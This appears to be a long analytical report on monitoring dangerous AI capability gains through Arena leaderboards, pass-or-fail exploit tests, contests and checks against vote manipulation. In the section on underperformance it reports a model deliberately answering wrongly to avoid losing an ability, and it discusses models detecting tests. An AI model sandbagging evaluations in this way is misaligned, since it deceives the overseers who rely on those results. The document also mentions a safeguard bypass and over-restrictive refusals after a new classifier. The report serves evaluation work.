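The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provides a before-and-after comparison. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It maintains that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level skills, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

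Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes changes to the safeguards, not to the model itself. A new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

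Direct testing showed the loss clearly. On the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, the returned model solved 54.8% of tasks, roughly 10 percentage points fewer than in June, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It still ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%, and its results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. By the author's calculation, a fall of that size would mean that about half of the software tasks were rerouted to Opus 4.8, assuming that none were rerouted in June and that Opus 4.8 did as well on the rerouted tasks as on the whole benchmark.

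Fable 5's text rating on Arena hardly changed, going from about 1510 points in June to 1507 in early September and 1504 in late November. The June figure is the least certain, because the model had been public for only a few days. Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes and an interval of ±11 at a similar stage. If Fable 5's June rating was about as uncertain, a real fall of 10 points would also fit these figures.

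The formula predicts a smaller fall. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points on the coding board, so voters should prefer it in about 52% of contests. If the new classifier rerouted a tenth of all text prompts, Fable 5's rating would fall by less than 2 points. Some of its coding votes may already reflect rerouted answers, which would make the two models look more alike than they are. But even if voters preferred Fable 5's own answers to Opus 4.8's 60% of the time, the fall would be about 7 points (author's calculations).

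A loss of function is a fair test for a monitor meant to catch gains, because when two models are almost evenly matched, the formula weights a fall in win rate the same as a rise. In some ways the July change should have been easier to notice than a new hacking skill, because coding is a common use of these models and users can tell that an answer fails more easily than they can tell that an exploit works. But Opus 4.8 is a capable substitute, so many voters may have lost little.

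Arena's handling of the return made the change harder to measure from public scores. On 12 July it updated Fable 5's scores on Code Arena (its web development board) and its vision, document and search boards to use only votes from 1 July onwards. This kept the old system's votes from distorting the new one's scores, but removed the June scores outsiders would need for comparison. Arena's notice doesn't mention the text board, where votes from both periods are presumably still pooled. For monitoring, it would be better to list the two versions separately, as LMSYS eventually did with GPT-4 in 2023.

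Two episodes at one company are too few to estimate how often a rating would fail to reflect a dangerous gain, or how late it would reflect one. Neither episode is a clear example of such a gain, since the voters never saw Mythos 5 and the July change removed function. But the episodes do show that a flat text rating is no evidence that a developer lacks a model with a dangerous new ability. Fable 5's rating was flat while Anthropic had a model that built a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts.

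### Where Arena did show a difference

Harder tasks separate the models much better. In early September, Fable 5.1 was 133 points above Fable 5 on the front-end development board, which implies it would win about 68% of contests between them. On the text board, it was 3 points below. The text board therefore didn't show a large gain in a common and harmless skill, and dilution alone can't easily explain this. Many everyday prompts are probably too easy to separate the two models, and voters may care more about style.

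Fable 5's strength also showed on Arena's leaderboard for agents, where it ranked first at its debut, as Arena (2026) announced when the model returned. That leaderboard scores outcomes instead of raw win rates. In November, Fable 5.2 led it with 27.4%, against 19.1% for the next model, but ranked seventh on the text leaderboard.

This is good evidence against dismissing ratings. Mythos Preview was broadly capable rather than a hacking specialist, and Anthropic's own index of general capability also rose faster than its earlier trend with that model. Anyone watching the agent board in June would have seen that something important had arrived, but they wouldn't have learned that the underlying model could write browser exploits, because the safeguards apply to agents too. When a model takes first place on such a board, that is a reason to run cyber tests promptly.

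### Forecasts from Arena scores

General ratings predict many specific abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used them to forecast how well the best AI agents would do on three benchmarks. It used a straight line to predict the leading Arena score from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that score into a benchmark result. Apollo chose this method after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six other benchmarks. It did so partly because of the results and partly because Arena scores and release dates are public, while training compute often is not.

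One of the three benchmarks was Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. For agents with well-optimised tools and prompts, Apollo forecast a score of 66% in January 2026 and 90% by December 2026, with a 95% interval for reaching 90% from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every challenge in a 35-challenge subset on all ten attempts. The 90% milestone came about eight months before the central forecast, at the start of the interval.

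That is a respectable result for a forecast made in February 2025 from so little data, but it underestimated progress, which is the more dangerous error. Apollo had warned that this could happen because nearly all the models behind its curves predated the heavy use of reinforcement learning and of extra computation when answering. Some of its researchers thought the estimates were too conservative.

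The forecasts worked as well as they did because abilities tend to improve together. Apollo cites earlier research in which a single statistical factor explained around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between models. An Arena rating can stand in for that factor, at least while the leading models differ enough for voters to tell them apart. The rating doesn't capture the remaining variation, which includes sudden gains in a single ability.

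Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 show how large that remainder can be. Their text ratings are only two points apart, at 1505 and 1507, so any smooth curve from text ratings to hacking scores must predict almost the same result for both. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and the model underlying Fable 5 scored 83.8%. If an evaluator has both a rating and a direct test, and a model scores far above what its rating predicts, its hacking skill has probably improved more than its general quality. The evaluator should then look more closely, even if the leaderboard shows no sudden change.

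## Build comparisons that measure dangerous capabilities

Gains in a dangerous capability are hard to see on a general leaderboard, mainly because so few of its comparisons depend on that capability. A monitor can raise the share that do by keeping only the relevant votes from an existing leaderboard, running separate contests on chosen tasks, or recording whether a model completes each task instead of collecting votes.

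### Filter an existing stream of votes

Filtering takes little extra work because the votes already exist. Arena's Expert board, launched in November 2025, keeps only the hardest prompts from expert users, about 5.5% of the total. If all the hacking prompts in the running example pass that filter, the domain share rises from 1% to 18% and the expected shift grows from 2.1 points to 38. But the board has fewer votes. The table shows the number of new votes at which the shift equals the margin of error of a 95% interval, though catching the change reliably would take more. These are the author's calculations and assume evenly matched opponents and no ties.

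| Votes used | Expected shift | Votes needed on that board | Votes needed across the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 points | 107,000 | 107,000 |
| Expert prompts | 38 points | 320 | 5,900 |
| Hacking prompts only | 241 points | 11 | 1,100 |

Claude Opus 4.6 received about 1,100 votes a week this autumn. At that pace, detecting the capability gain would take nearly two years on the overall board, five weeks on the Expert board, and one week on a board limited to hacking prompts. Keeping only one vote in 100 enlarges both the rating shift and the noise, so the ratio of shift to noise improves only tenfold. The one-week estimate also assumes that voters can judge an exploit. If only a third of them can and the rest choose at random, detection would take nine weeks.

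Published ratings show that a narrower leaderboard can separate models with nearly equal ratings on the main one. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were rated 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but 1545 and 1440 on expert ones. Opus 4.5's expected win rate against Grok 4.1 is therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. However, Arena selects expert prompts for difficulty, not danger, so a model could gain 40 points on the expert leaderboard by getting better at tax law. The scores also still come from votes on the served system, so refusals and voters' mistakes affect them.

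A filter for dangerous topics would find few conversations. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena took 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. If Arena took every such request it found, these topics together make up 0.4% of conversations, less than half the domain share in the running example. A topic is also only a rough guide to an ability, since most questions about computer security don't need an expert hacker to answer.

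### What Arena's agent boards measure

Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, covers longer and harder tasks than its chat leaderboards and doesn't use head-to-head votes. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and measures how the session goes. A model's score is the difference between its results and those expected from a model drawn from a baseline group. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even though no two models attempt the same task.

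At launch, the score averaged five signals:

- whether users marked the task a success
- whether they praised the agent more than they complained
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when users corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

This score gives recent sessions more weight, so it should reflect a change in a served system sooner than a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole history would.

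A gain in hacking would still be heavily diluted by other tasks, because an agent gets the same credit for writing a working exploit as for building a film watchlist. Users gave the agents 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging it. Computer security is not among the large categories that Arena lists.

The score's definition has also changed. Arena revised the correction signal on 30 September and the command signal on 12 October, and says the second revision shifted many models. In November it replaced the original scores with an index that looks like a rating. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of the next model, but 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the task-completion signal. A monitor should therefore store each signal separately, along with the version of the method that produced it.

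The Alignment Index, which Arena added in October 2026, covers misbehaviour during real work, such as acting without permission, making false attributions and falsely claiming to have finished a job. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that alignment improves from one generation to the next. If a model learned to break into banks but did so only when asked, its score on this index would not fall. In a report on how agents handle sensitive data, Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) says that testers should evaluate capability and safety separately. An agent may behave well in a test only because it is too weak to do harm.

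Arena's agent safety board, published on 3 December, comes closest to covering dangerous tasks. Arena ran each of 735 requests five times on each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a sandbox without internet access. Other models graded whether the agent had helped. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These figures measure the agents' willingness to help more than their skill. An evaluator has to run an exploit that an agent provides to find out whether it works.

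### Use pass-or-fail tests when the result can be checked

BB Arena, which has no evident connection to Arena, does run the exploits. It gives each model 100 private web and API targets without source code or hints. Each target has four stages, from the first break to completing the attack, and a model solves a target only if it proves all four. A monitor should also record results for each stage, since these can improve before the number of solved targets does. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of 100. The operator sells similar targets as AI training material, so it has an interest in the results. The only Anthropic models listed are Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, so the top score doesn't measure what Fable or Mythos can do.

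A pass rate shows gains that all models share, which leave ratings unchanged. It also wastes less data than a rating. When a model that solves half of the targets is compared with one that solves a fifth, half of their contests are ties because both succeed or both fail (author's calculation, assuming independent results).

Absolute tests also suit laboratory protocols, because two protocols that fail at the same step are equally useless to an attacker, even if expert readers strongly prefer one. Checking protocols is slower, though. An expert can mark a protocol against a list of steps that must be right, or novices can try to carry it out. The strongest evidence comes from giving only some of the novices access to the model and comparing their success rates.

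### Use contests when there is no answer key

Persuasion and negotiation have no correct answer, and success depends on the other person. A persuasiveness score of 7 out of 10 is hard to interpret, but evaluators can easily ask which of two models changed more minds. Pairwise contests also have no ceiling, because a better model can always beat the current best.

The result should depend on what people do, not on which argument they admire. In a persuasion contest, two models could argue for the same claim to comparable groups, and the model whose listeners changed their views more would win. In a negotiation, the models should play each case twice and swap roles, since selling may be easier than buying. Skilled human persuaders should compete as well. Without them, the ratings show which model is most persuasive but not whether any model is more persuasive than a professional.

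Such contests need many people. Suppose one model moves its listeners by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale and another by 8, with a standard deviation of 25 points between listeners. If each contest compares one listener from each group, the more persuasive model wins only about 54.5% of the time, and it takes about 470 contests for its lead to exceed the margin of error. Comparing the average changes takes about 300 pairs of listeners (author's calculations, assuming normally distributed changes). Even where contests are the natural format, a monitor should record the margin as well as the winner.

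Researchers have extended contests beyond chat. Wang, Wang and colleagues built *Computer Agent Arena*, where people compare agents that operate a computer. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports on 466 cybersecurity matches between AI agents. It contrasts these with the usual tests, in which a model works alone and often solves more than 80% of the problems. If ten agents had shared the 466 matches equally, each would have played about 93, for a margin of error of about 71 points (author's calculation). That margin would be small enough to detect a 241-point jump, but not a 50-point one.

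### How chess detects implausible strength

To catch cheats, the international chess federation, FIDE, examines players' moves as well as their ratings. It screens games with a statistical method developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The method uses a player's rating to estimate how often someone of that strength would choose the same move as a chess engine, and how serious their mistakes would be. It then measures how far the player's actual moves depart from those estimates.

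An invented example shows why this works faster. A grandmaster is expected to score 4.5 out of 9 in a tournament but scores 8. With K at 10, FIDE's value for top players, that adds 35 rating points, which an honest player might also gain in a very good week. The rating uses only the nine results, but the engine check can use the roughly 270 moves played after the memorised openings. If a player of that strength would normally match the engine on 55% of those moves, and this one matched it on 70%, the difference would be about five standard deviations (author's calculation, treating moves as independent).

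The same approach works on votes on AI answers. An evaluator who has the answers behind a leaderboard can run the code in them, check whether it does what the user asked, whichever answer the voter preferred, and compare the model's success rate with the rate expected from its rating. In both settings, the method can miss rare events. A player who consults an engine for one decisive move per game barely changes the match rate, just as a model that uses its new skill in one answer out of a thousand barely changes the average.

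### Choose the tasks, opponents and judges

The capability threshold should determine the tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment. Relative assessments compare a new model with earlier ones, often on benchmarks. Bottleneck assessments test a skill that experts believe attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. Threat simulations have people or models carry out a large part of an attack in a safe setting.

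The Forum recommends that relative assessments use tests that correlate strongly with broad abilities such as mathematics and scientific understanding. This saves effort when a model is clearly weaker than its predecessors, but it is a poor way to find a sudden gain in one skill because, as the Forum acknowledges, models can perform alike on general tests while improving in a narrow, risky domain. A monitor for sudden gains should therefore rely mainly on bottleneck tasks, and threat simulations can follow when a model does well on those tasks.

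Tasks must also have the right difficulty. A gain of 241 points multiplies the odds of success by four, and the effect on the pass rate depends on the starting point (author's calculations):

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% |

The change is largest for tasks that the best current models solve between a fifth and half of the time. A good task set also includes some tasks that no model solves yet, so that it stays useful after the next gain, and some easy ones to confirm that the test setup works.

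For contests, a monitor needs several reference models of different strengths. If there is only one, a strong newcomer may beat it almost every time, and its quirks can distort the comparison. Open-weight models are the safest choice because the evaluator can store them and nobody else can change them. For example, the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3.1 Flash solved 12 and 9 of BB Arena's targets, respectively. Stronger references may have to come from developers willing to preserve an old version. The evaluator should freeze the reference models' tools and settings along with their weights.

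Answers should be graded with an automatic check if a suitable one exists, since that is the best method. Otherwise, experts should compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. AI judges are cheaper and faster, and since July 2026 Arena has used automatic scores to rate new models before enough people have voted. But Arena also found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those answers. A monitor that uses AI judges should exclude any judge related to a model being compared and have experts re-grade a sample of the comparisons.

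*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues) has models judge one another on values such as kindness and gives more weight to the judges that the others rate highly. This weighting may reduce the influence of one odd judge. But if the models are rating dangerous skills and all mistake a plausible exploit for a working one, it could produce confident agreement on the wrong answer.

Finally, the tasks have to stay out of training data, or a model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of finding one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Privacy makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check, so an evaluator could publish old ones as it retires them. Testing a model through its developer's servers also reveals the tasks to the developer, so some should stay in reserve. A model that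 does much better on the old tasks than on the reserved ones was probably trained on the old ones.

### Saturated tests

Once the leading models solve nearly all of a test, their scores can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Claude Mythos Preview reached that point in April 2026 on a 35-challenge subset of Cybench. METR had a similar problem earlier that year when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours because the model had already solved more than 80% of the tasks.

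BB Arena's top score of 22 leaves more room for improvement, but by the same odds calculation, one 241-point gain would raise it to 53, and a second to 82. Harder tasks take time and money to build, so an evaluator needs to start on the next set while the current one still separates the models.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and evaluators can fail at this in several ways. The simplest mistake is testing a deployed system whose safeguards block the task, so the Forum advises evaluators to distinguish refusals from inability.

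Another mistake is to give a model only one attempt at each task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 of BB Arena's targets on its first attempt and 21 in total, so a single attempt would have missed almost a fifth of its successes. On Arena's agent safety board, agents complied with an average of about 15% of requests in a single run and 28.8% over five. An attacker can keep trying, so a monitor should report how success grows with the number of attempts.

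Tools and budgets also affect comparisons. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The choice of harness could greatly affect the cost even when success rates were similar, so a model with an inefficient harness may use up a fixed budget before it finishes. Better tools can also raise a model's results suddenly when the model itself hasn't improved. An evaluator that upgrades the harness between two tests should rerun the reference models with the new one.

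### Models that underperform on purpose

A capable model might also fail deliberately. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to multiplication problems after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove the ability. The experiment showed that a model can do this without being told to. But the setup was artificial and the model is now old, and the result doesn't establish how often current models hide dangerous skills in real evaluations.

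A model can act on such a motive only if it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this awareness a key issue for model evaluations. To make its tests more realistic, the institute built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Dangerous tasks are harder to make realistic, because a request to attack a bank's network looks like a test to any model that knows how evaluators work.

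Evaluators can look for implausibly weak results, much as chess authorities look for implausibly strong play. A model that lacks a skill should fail more often as tasks get harder. A model may be deliberately underperforming if it solves difficult problems but fails easy ones that need the same steps, or if it does better in ordinary use than in tests. Evaluators can also train a copy of the model briefly on a few solved tasks. A sudden return to expert performance would suggest that the model already had the ability. None of these checks is conclusive, because a model could deliberately fail in a believable pattern. For a closed model, the training check also requires access that normally only the developer can give.

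## Rule out other causes of a rating change

A model's rating can jump when its abilities haven't changed, for example because the operator started counting votes differently or the developer submitted the version that voters like best. The rating can also stay flat through a real gain. In the running example, the new hacking ability adds only 2.1 points to the overall rating, and most of the causes below can move a rating by more than that.

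| Cause | Documented case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for counting votes | Arena added votes from converted chats in May 2026 | Refit the old votes under the new rules |
| Different prompts | Russian prompts on Arena rose from 1% to 15.7% in 20 months | Reweight the votes to the old mix |
| Retired opponents | 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing by April 2025 | Compare with reference models over the same days |
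| Different style | GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models once the fit allowed for style | Fit with and without style, and check whether the answers work |
| Best of several versions | Meta tested 27 private variants before Llama 4 | Use only votes cast after the choice |
| Different model from the one released | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Test the released version |
| False votes | Two votes decided first place in one Arena dataset | Repeat the comparison with known judges |

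### Changes in how votes are counted

Arena began counting votes from a new source on 12 May 2026, according to its changelog. Since March it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles were longer, harder and more often about coding, and they included the context of an earlier conversation, so a model that was good at coding could gain points without improving. Arena gradually added the votes collected since March over the month after 12 May, so the effect could look like a slow improvement on a chart instead of a sudden jump.

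The new votes favored the answer on the left and any model from the same developer as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding covariates, which are extra terms for circumstances that affect the result, to the Bradley-Terry fit. Fang and colleagues distinguish covariates that stay with a competitor from those that change between comparisons, such as home advantage in sport, and both of Arena's are the second kind. Without these corrections, the bias could easily exceed the signal in the running example. If a tenth of a model's votes came from chats whose earlier answers were by its own developer's models, and this raised its win rate in those chats by 5 percentage points, its overall rating would rise by about 3.5 points (author's calculation).

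Arena discards a converted chat if the user skips the vote, so these votes include no ties. The lack of ties can by itself widen the rating gaps between models. Suppose one model wins 60% of the decisive votes against another, 30% of all votes are ties, and a tie counts as half a win. The gap is 49 points with ties and 70 without them (author's calculation).

In January 2026 Arena rebuilt its data pipeline so that its filters, including those for data quality and for prompts that reveal a model's identity, applied more consistently to all votes. It reported minimal changes in rank but warned that scores based on few votes might move more. Newly released models usually have few votes, and they are also the most important ones to monitor.

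Outside events can force such changes too. After Google's image model "nano-banana" became popular in August 2025, Arena found people asking for pictures in battles where the models couldn't produce any. It filtered those prompts out of the vision board on 2 September and the text board on 8 September. The company hosting a model can also affect its score. In August 2026, Arena replaced the scores of two image models it had tested through fal.ai with scores from the models' native endpoints.

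### Changes in what users ask

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited data from 2 million Arena battles between January 2024 and April 2025 and also examined older prompts. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that won 60% of its Russian comparisons and half of all others would have gained about 10 rating points from the growth in Russian prompts alone (author's calculation).

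A changing mix of tasks distorts ratings more when models leave the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, one more common in early battles and the other in later ones. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the early kind but only 20% of the time on the later kind. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted toward its rating, but B no longer faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed. On the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

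### Style control and what it may remove

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. If a developer updates a model so that it writes more headings and lists, its rating may rise even though the content is no better. Style control handles this with covariates, much like Arena's corrections for position and developer. In the version that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, the formula becomes

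P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where σ is again the logistic curve, β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The fit estimates the strengths and the weights together. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). The other features are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

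When Li and colleagues applied style control to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), so a chart of published scores that spans that month mixes ratings with and without style control.

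The weights in the formula are uncertain. *RSI Arena* estimated the weight of length in two stages of its voting and got 0.17 and 0.39, compared with 0.25 in Arena's 2024 figures. The interval for the lower estimate included zero. Re-estimating the weights every week could by itself change the ratings, so a monitor should fix the weights in advance.

The more serious problem for detecting dangerous gains is that longer answers are often better. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Suppose a model used to answer hacking requests with a short, vague outline and now supplies a complete exploit. If the fit attributes 30 points to the extra length, a gain of 241 points within that domain appears as 211, and a gain of 40 appears as 10 (author's calculation). Arena later added controls for emoji and sentiment, and similarly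 warned that a positive tone may be correlated with quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French arena, cautions against treating a style-controlled rating as a measure of skill alone.

These features don't cover everything that voters notice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time on its leaderboard, since faster hardware might otherwise be mistaken for a better model. A monitor should publish ratings with and without style control. If a jump appears only in the ratings without style control, the model may have become wordier, or it may have started giving fuller answers that work. Running the code or checking the facts in its answers will usually show which happened.

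### Choosing the best of several versions

Private testing lets a developer release whichever variant scored best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They argued that choosing the highest-scoring variant inflates its rating.

The inflation is easy to calculate when the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1500. After 1,000 votes each, their measured ratings vary around 1500 with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of the ten ratings is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 1517. The table gives the expected inflation for other cases (author's calculations, assuming evenly matched opponents, independent votes and no ties).

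| Identical variants | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger but inconsistent gains. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. By the same arithmetic, the variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the 100-point gain and 27 points to produce the 50-point gain. Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table.

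Singh and colleagues also ran a real test with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point difference is well within its margin of error, about 30 points (author's calculation). But the overlap doesn't resolve the complaint about selection, because a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise.

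Arena's note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that some variants really are better than others, and Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find them. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 1,000 votes each, the best one appears to be 35 points above average, of which about 27 are real and 8 are luck (author's calculation). Fresh votes would remove only the 8 points of luck. Arena is right that the other 27 aren't a statistical error, but they matter more for monitoring because they may not reflect a new ability. The developer could have obtained them by picking the variant with the most likeable tone.

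Unequal sampling was the other main complaint. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience, and that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. But ten times as many votes make the confidence interval about three times narrower, so the same gain can be detected sooner in a model that Arena shows often than in one it shows rarely.

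A developer whose models appear in more battles also gets more prompts to train on. Of the prompts submitted in December 2024, 7.3% were submitted again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The total gain is about 204 points (author's calculation), close to the 241 in the running example. None of the training mixes improved results on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a model that improves only on a leaderboard's own prompts has probably adapted to the leaderboard rather than become more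 capable in general.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. Arena adopted neither rule. Its current policy still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it keeps testing it and publishes the score. Arena labels a pre-tested model's score "preliminary". If it later drops the old votes, luck in those votes no longer affects the score. If it pools them with new votes instead, the 17-point inflation from ten copies shrinks to about 4 points after 3,000 new votes (author's calculation). A monitor should count only votes cast after the developer made its choice.

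### Testing one model and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After users raised questions, LMArena, as Arena was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies, according to its statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April (*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, The Decoder, 2025).

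Anyone who took 1417 as the released model's rating would have overestimated that model. The Decoder adds that score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. It would be worse for safety if a developer submitted a weaker or more restricted version than the one it later sold, because the rating would then understate the capabilities available to users.

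When Arena lists a model before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. An evaluator can check this for an open-weight model by running the published files. For a closed model, the best available check is to send the same prompts to the leaderboard's version and the public one and compare the answers.

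### False votes

Missing votes, like reversed ones, can change the order of closely rated models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, was enough to change the top-ranked model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of votes to a record of about 1.7 million could improve a model's rank.

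*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimates of how far manipulation can move a model up the rankings. In simulations on about 100,000 public Arena votes, each of three kinds of manipulation could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Moving up two or three places took under 2% of the votes, while the largest gains took more, up to a limit of 10%. On today's Arena, which had collected more than 5 million votes by February 2026, 10% would be more than 500,000 votes. Many neighbouring models are also only a point or two apart, so a rise of several places can be a small change in rating.

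It is more useful for a monitor to know how many votes it takes to move a rating by a given number of points. For a model with 27,189 votes, about 390 extra wins would produce a false gain of 10 points. Only 82 would imitate the 2.1-point gain in the running example, and the same number of extra losses would hide it (author's calculations).

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing two models' order with clearly separated confidence intervals took, on average, about 13 times as many targeted changes as swapping their ranks. Requiring separated intervals is therefore an easy defence, but not a sufficient one. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also filters out prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. The vote-rigging paper tested several defences and concluded that stronger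 ones were needed. Fleisig and colleagues propose further safeguards against each kind of manipulation. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by recruiting its own judges and repeating any important comparison with them.

### What to do when a rating jumps

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator collects 20,000 votes on a model every two weeks, and the model's rating rises by 14 points from one period to the next. The margin of error for such a difference is about 7 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

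| Stage of the investigation | Rise still unexplained |
|---|---|
| Ratings as first calculated | 14 points |
| After refitting the old votes under the new rules | 10 points |
| After restoring the old mix of prompts | 4 points |
| After subtracting the reference models' average rise | 3 points |

The evaluator starts with its log, which should record every change to the filters, statistical model, prompts, hosting and list of competitors. It should also include any announced change to the served system, such as the stricter safeguards on Fable 5 when it returned in July. Here the log includes a new vote filter. Applying that filter to the previous fortnight's votes raises the old rating by 4 points, so those 4 points come from the filter rather than the model. This check requires the raw votes, including any that the old filter rejected. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders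 can only partly repeat the check.

The evaluator next checks whether the prompt mix has changed. Coding prompts have grown from 20% of the total to 30%, and the model wins 58% of its coding comparisons but 49% of the rest. This shift has raised its overall win rate from 50.8% to 51.7%, which adds about 6 points to its rating. To undo this, the evaluator weights each new vote by its category's old share divided by its new share: 0.67 for coding and 1.14 for everything else. Here, the weighting reduces precision as much as losing about 5% of the votes would, but the loss grows quickly if a category has become rare. Reweighting also can't correct for changes inside a category, such as harder coding questions.

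Reference models can help detect some of the changes that the categories miss. If their ratings rose over the same days, something in the voting probably changed. The comparison works best with references that have similar strengths to the suspect model, because harder coding questions would raise the ratings of models that are good at coding and lower the ratings of models that are better at essays. In the example, the references' ratings rose by 1 point on average, which leaves 3 points of the suspect model's rise unexplained.

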